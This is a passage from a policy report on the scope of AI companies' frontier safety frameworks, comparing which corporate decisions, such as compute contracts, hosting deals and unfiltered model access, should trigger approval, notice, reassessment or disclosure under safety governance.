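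This evaluation can't show whether widening the scope to leases or loans would make a company safer, because its governance criteria mainly concern who makes decisions and who checks them. The criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. A company with an excellent officer, committee and auditor could score well even if they reviewed only model releases.

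Google's framework weakens the assumption that narrow frameworks are easy to check. It governs fewer kinds of corporate decision than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but Stelling and colleagues found that it relied heavily on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the study's criteria give credit for some of the same governance rules that make Anthropic's scope wide. Even so, a framework can cover few kinds of decision and still have vague rules.

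A high score also doesn't prove good practice. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the filters on the labeling platforms were off for almost the whole time it was in force. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether companies keep their promises or whether the promised processes are any good. Their ranking also partly measures how closely a company follows SaferAI's ideas, and SaferAI had helped with the framework of G42, which came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the individual judgments.

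Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses of a framework: helping a company learn and organize its own work, and letting outsiders hold the company to account. They concluded that current frameworks suit the first use better. This distinction helps explain the disagreement over scope. A loosely worded clause on finance might be useful inside a company because it would prompt somebody to raise the subject, but it would be almost useless to a regulator, who would need a number or a date.

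### Three questions about each decision

The arguments so far do not settle which decisions need a rule. The following test, which is this report's own and does not come from any framework or standard, asks three questions about each decision:

1. Did it change a fact on which a risk assessment relied?
2. Did it make a later safeguard or pause harder?
3. Could another body have caught the problem in time?

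A decision that changes a fact an existing assessment relies on makes that assessment unreliable. A decision that makes it harder to pause may leave the current assessment accurate but limit how the company can respond to the next one. If another body can act in time, a new rule in the framework may only create paperwork.

| Decision | Changed a fact behind an assessment? | Made a later safeguard or pause harder? | Could another body have caught it in time? |
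|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute commitments | Only where they added new hosts | Yes, for a pause of several years | Only its board; investors learned later |
| Anthropic's search for Gulf investment | No | Possibly | Only its board |
| OpenAI's recapitalization | No, but it affected who could overrule one | It could have, under the first plan | Yes, the attorneys general did |
| Claude in Microsoft's data centers | Probably, who could reach the weights | Slightly, with more sites to protect | No outside body had a clear role |
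| OpenAI's choice of Abu Dhabi | Not in 2025 | Yes, if partners expect the newest models | Partly, through export controls |
| Unfiltered models for labelers and testers | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft's test in India | No approved assessment existed | No | Yes, the joint safety board |
| The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms | Hardly | They would have | Yes, Anthropic's leaders refused |
| OpenAI's reported refusal of chips to its safety team | None known | Yes, by slowing safety research | No, there were no public figures |
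| OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers | Unclear | Possibly, by discouraging warnings | Only a court, and only afterwards |

Some of these answers are judgments about disputed facts, especially those on the dismissals and on Microsoft's data centers. They also benefit from hindsight.

Only two of the ten decisions clearly or probably changed a fact behind an existing assessment. Both concerned access to model weights or to unfiltered models. A framework that required a review whenever access changes would cover both without a chapter on purchasing or partnerships. Supporters of a narrow scope can fairly point out that Anthropic already had a rule for unfiltered access, and that a wider list of subjects would not necessarily have led anyone to apply that rule to the labeling platforms.

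A narrow scope works worst for decisions that restrict a company's later options. Compute commitments, a data center in Abu Dhabi and a shortage of chips for safety research would all have passed a check limited to whether current models were still safe. By the time a more dangerous model arrived, the company would have signed the contracts or lost the research time. SaferAI's scheme would also miss some of these decisions, unless the company counted its ability to pause as a safeguard.

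OpenAI's recapitalization is the best evidence for leaving decisions to other institutions, because the attorneys general obtained their conditions before the deal closed. But the attorneys general would have no similar authority over an ordinary company's contract for computing power.

In the Indian test, Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board, and the outcome of the Pentagon dispute depended on who was leading Anthropic. These cases show that a body is a real alternative to a framework only if it learns of a decision beforehand and can stop it or change its terms.

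A company could apply the test in advance only if its risk assessments recorded the facts they relied on. An assessment might record that the weights are at six named sites, that filters run on every platform except two, and that eight people can investigate an alert at any hour. Anyone planning a move, a contract or a layoff could then check the plan against those facts. Without that record, staff would have to guess which facts mattered, and the people who ran the labeling platforms would probably have guessed wrong.

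### Approval before signing

The strictest of the four designs would bar the company from signing certain contracts or making certain staffing changes until a safety officer or committee agreed. It is the only one that lets someone outside the business team stop a compute commitment.

If a company signs 2,000 contracts a year and each takes four hours to review, the reviews would take 8,000 hours, or the work of four or five people. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford their salaries. Delay would be a bigger problem, because a cloud company with scarce chips may sell them to somebody else while the committee deliberates. And if only ten of the 2,000 contracts affect catastrophic risk, reviewers may begin to approve contracts out of habit.

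Requiring approval for only a few kinds of contract would help with both problems, but it would not settle who should give that approval. Companies in other industries often separate the people who make a risky decision from those who challenge it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which role Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has. An officer who approved a hosting contract would have a reason to defend it if a later assessment showed that it was a mistake.

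A company can also approve almost anything if it judges its own reasoning. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's promise of a "strong argument" for safety on these grounds, writing, "They decide what is a good argument." He suggested any substantial increase in capabilities should need approval from the board, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A similar rule for the largest contracts would make approval harder to get under pressure, but also slower.

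A company has the most reason to abandon strict rules, as Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause. It might drop an approval rule the first time the rule threatened a deal it badly wanted.

### Notice to the safety officer

A duty of notice would require the people negotiating a deal to tell the safety officer about it before signing. Most notices would take minutes to write and need no reply, so the officer could concentrate on the few that looked dangerous. Anthropic already has a duty to review major contracts, and a duty of notice would add a guarantee that the officer hears about a contract while the company can still change it.

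Notice is ineffective if the person who receives it can't or won't act, as reportedly happened with the employees' warnings about monitoring at OpenAI. A useful rule would therefore include a waiting period, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with California, and let the officer bring objections to the board.

Vague wording is the other likely failure. If staff must report only "major" contracts, those who want a quick signature will tend to decide theirs is minor. Measurable conditions leave less room for this. A rule could require notice of any contract that adds a site for model weights, gives outsiders a model with weaker filters, or commits the company to pay more than a set share of its cash. Even then, a finance team might not recognize that a deal met the conditions, so the company would need to train the people who fill in the form.

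### Reassessment when conditions change

A company that chose reassessment would repeat the relevant parts of its risk assessment whenever a recorded fact changed. The amount of work would therefore depend on how much had changed, and most business decisions would not be delayed. The company should complete the reassessment before the change takes effect.

OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions is close to this. Google's experience shows how such a rule can weaken. Version 2.0 of its framework said that the safety case for a model "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. Version 3.0 said that these cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues counted this among several changes that weakened commitments without a clear justification. They accept that a company may improve its practice while simplifying its public text, but outsiders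 can't see whether that happened.

Reassessment also comes too late for a contract that the company can't leave, unless signing it counts as the change. And reassessment would never apply to a compute commitment if the list of recorded facts covered only models and safeguards. The company would also have to record a fact about itself, such as how many months of pause it could afford.

### Disclosure only

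The least burdensome design lets the company decide as it likes and requires it to explain the decision later. Anthropic's Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap partly work this way. The roadmap's goal of finding weaknesses in the company's filters had a target date and a measurable standard, and Anthropic completed it early. This suggests that publicity can motivate work when readers can tell whether the company has succeeded.

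Disclosure can also influence decisions before they are made. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues considered changing the filters or granting exemptions, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. This is one employee's impression of his own company, but it is plausible that having to explain changes discourages careless ones.

The main weakness of disclosure is that it can come after the decision. Readers learned the size of Anthropic's compute commitments only after the company had made them. A company may also redact the important part or publish nothing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

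Disclosure does help when a company quietly removes a rule, a failure that the other designs share. Anthropic now publishes marked-up comparisons of new versions of its policy with earlier ones. Readers would notice a deletion like the 2023 finance clause's even if the changelog did not mention it, but they would still have to persuade the company to restore the rule.

### Matching the design to the decision

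A company can use different designs for different decisions. Reassessment suits decisions that change a recorded fact, because it is proportionate and the company already knows how to do it. Notice suits contracts that would make a later pause or safeguard harder, provided the officer is told in time and can go to the board. For the few commitments that are very large and hard to cancel, the board itself should have to approve the effect on the company's ability to pause. Disclosure is enough when another body can act in time, and it provides a useful record in the remaining cases.

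This combination would still depend on honest sorting at the start. The person proposing a decision could answer the first two questions of the test in writing, and the officer would be free to disagree. An auditor could later compare the answers with the terms of a sample of contracts. That would reveal a department that always answered "no", which the officer and the board would otherwise be unlikely to notice.
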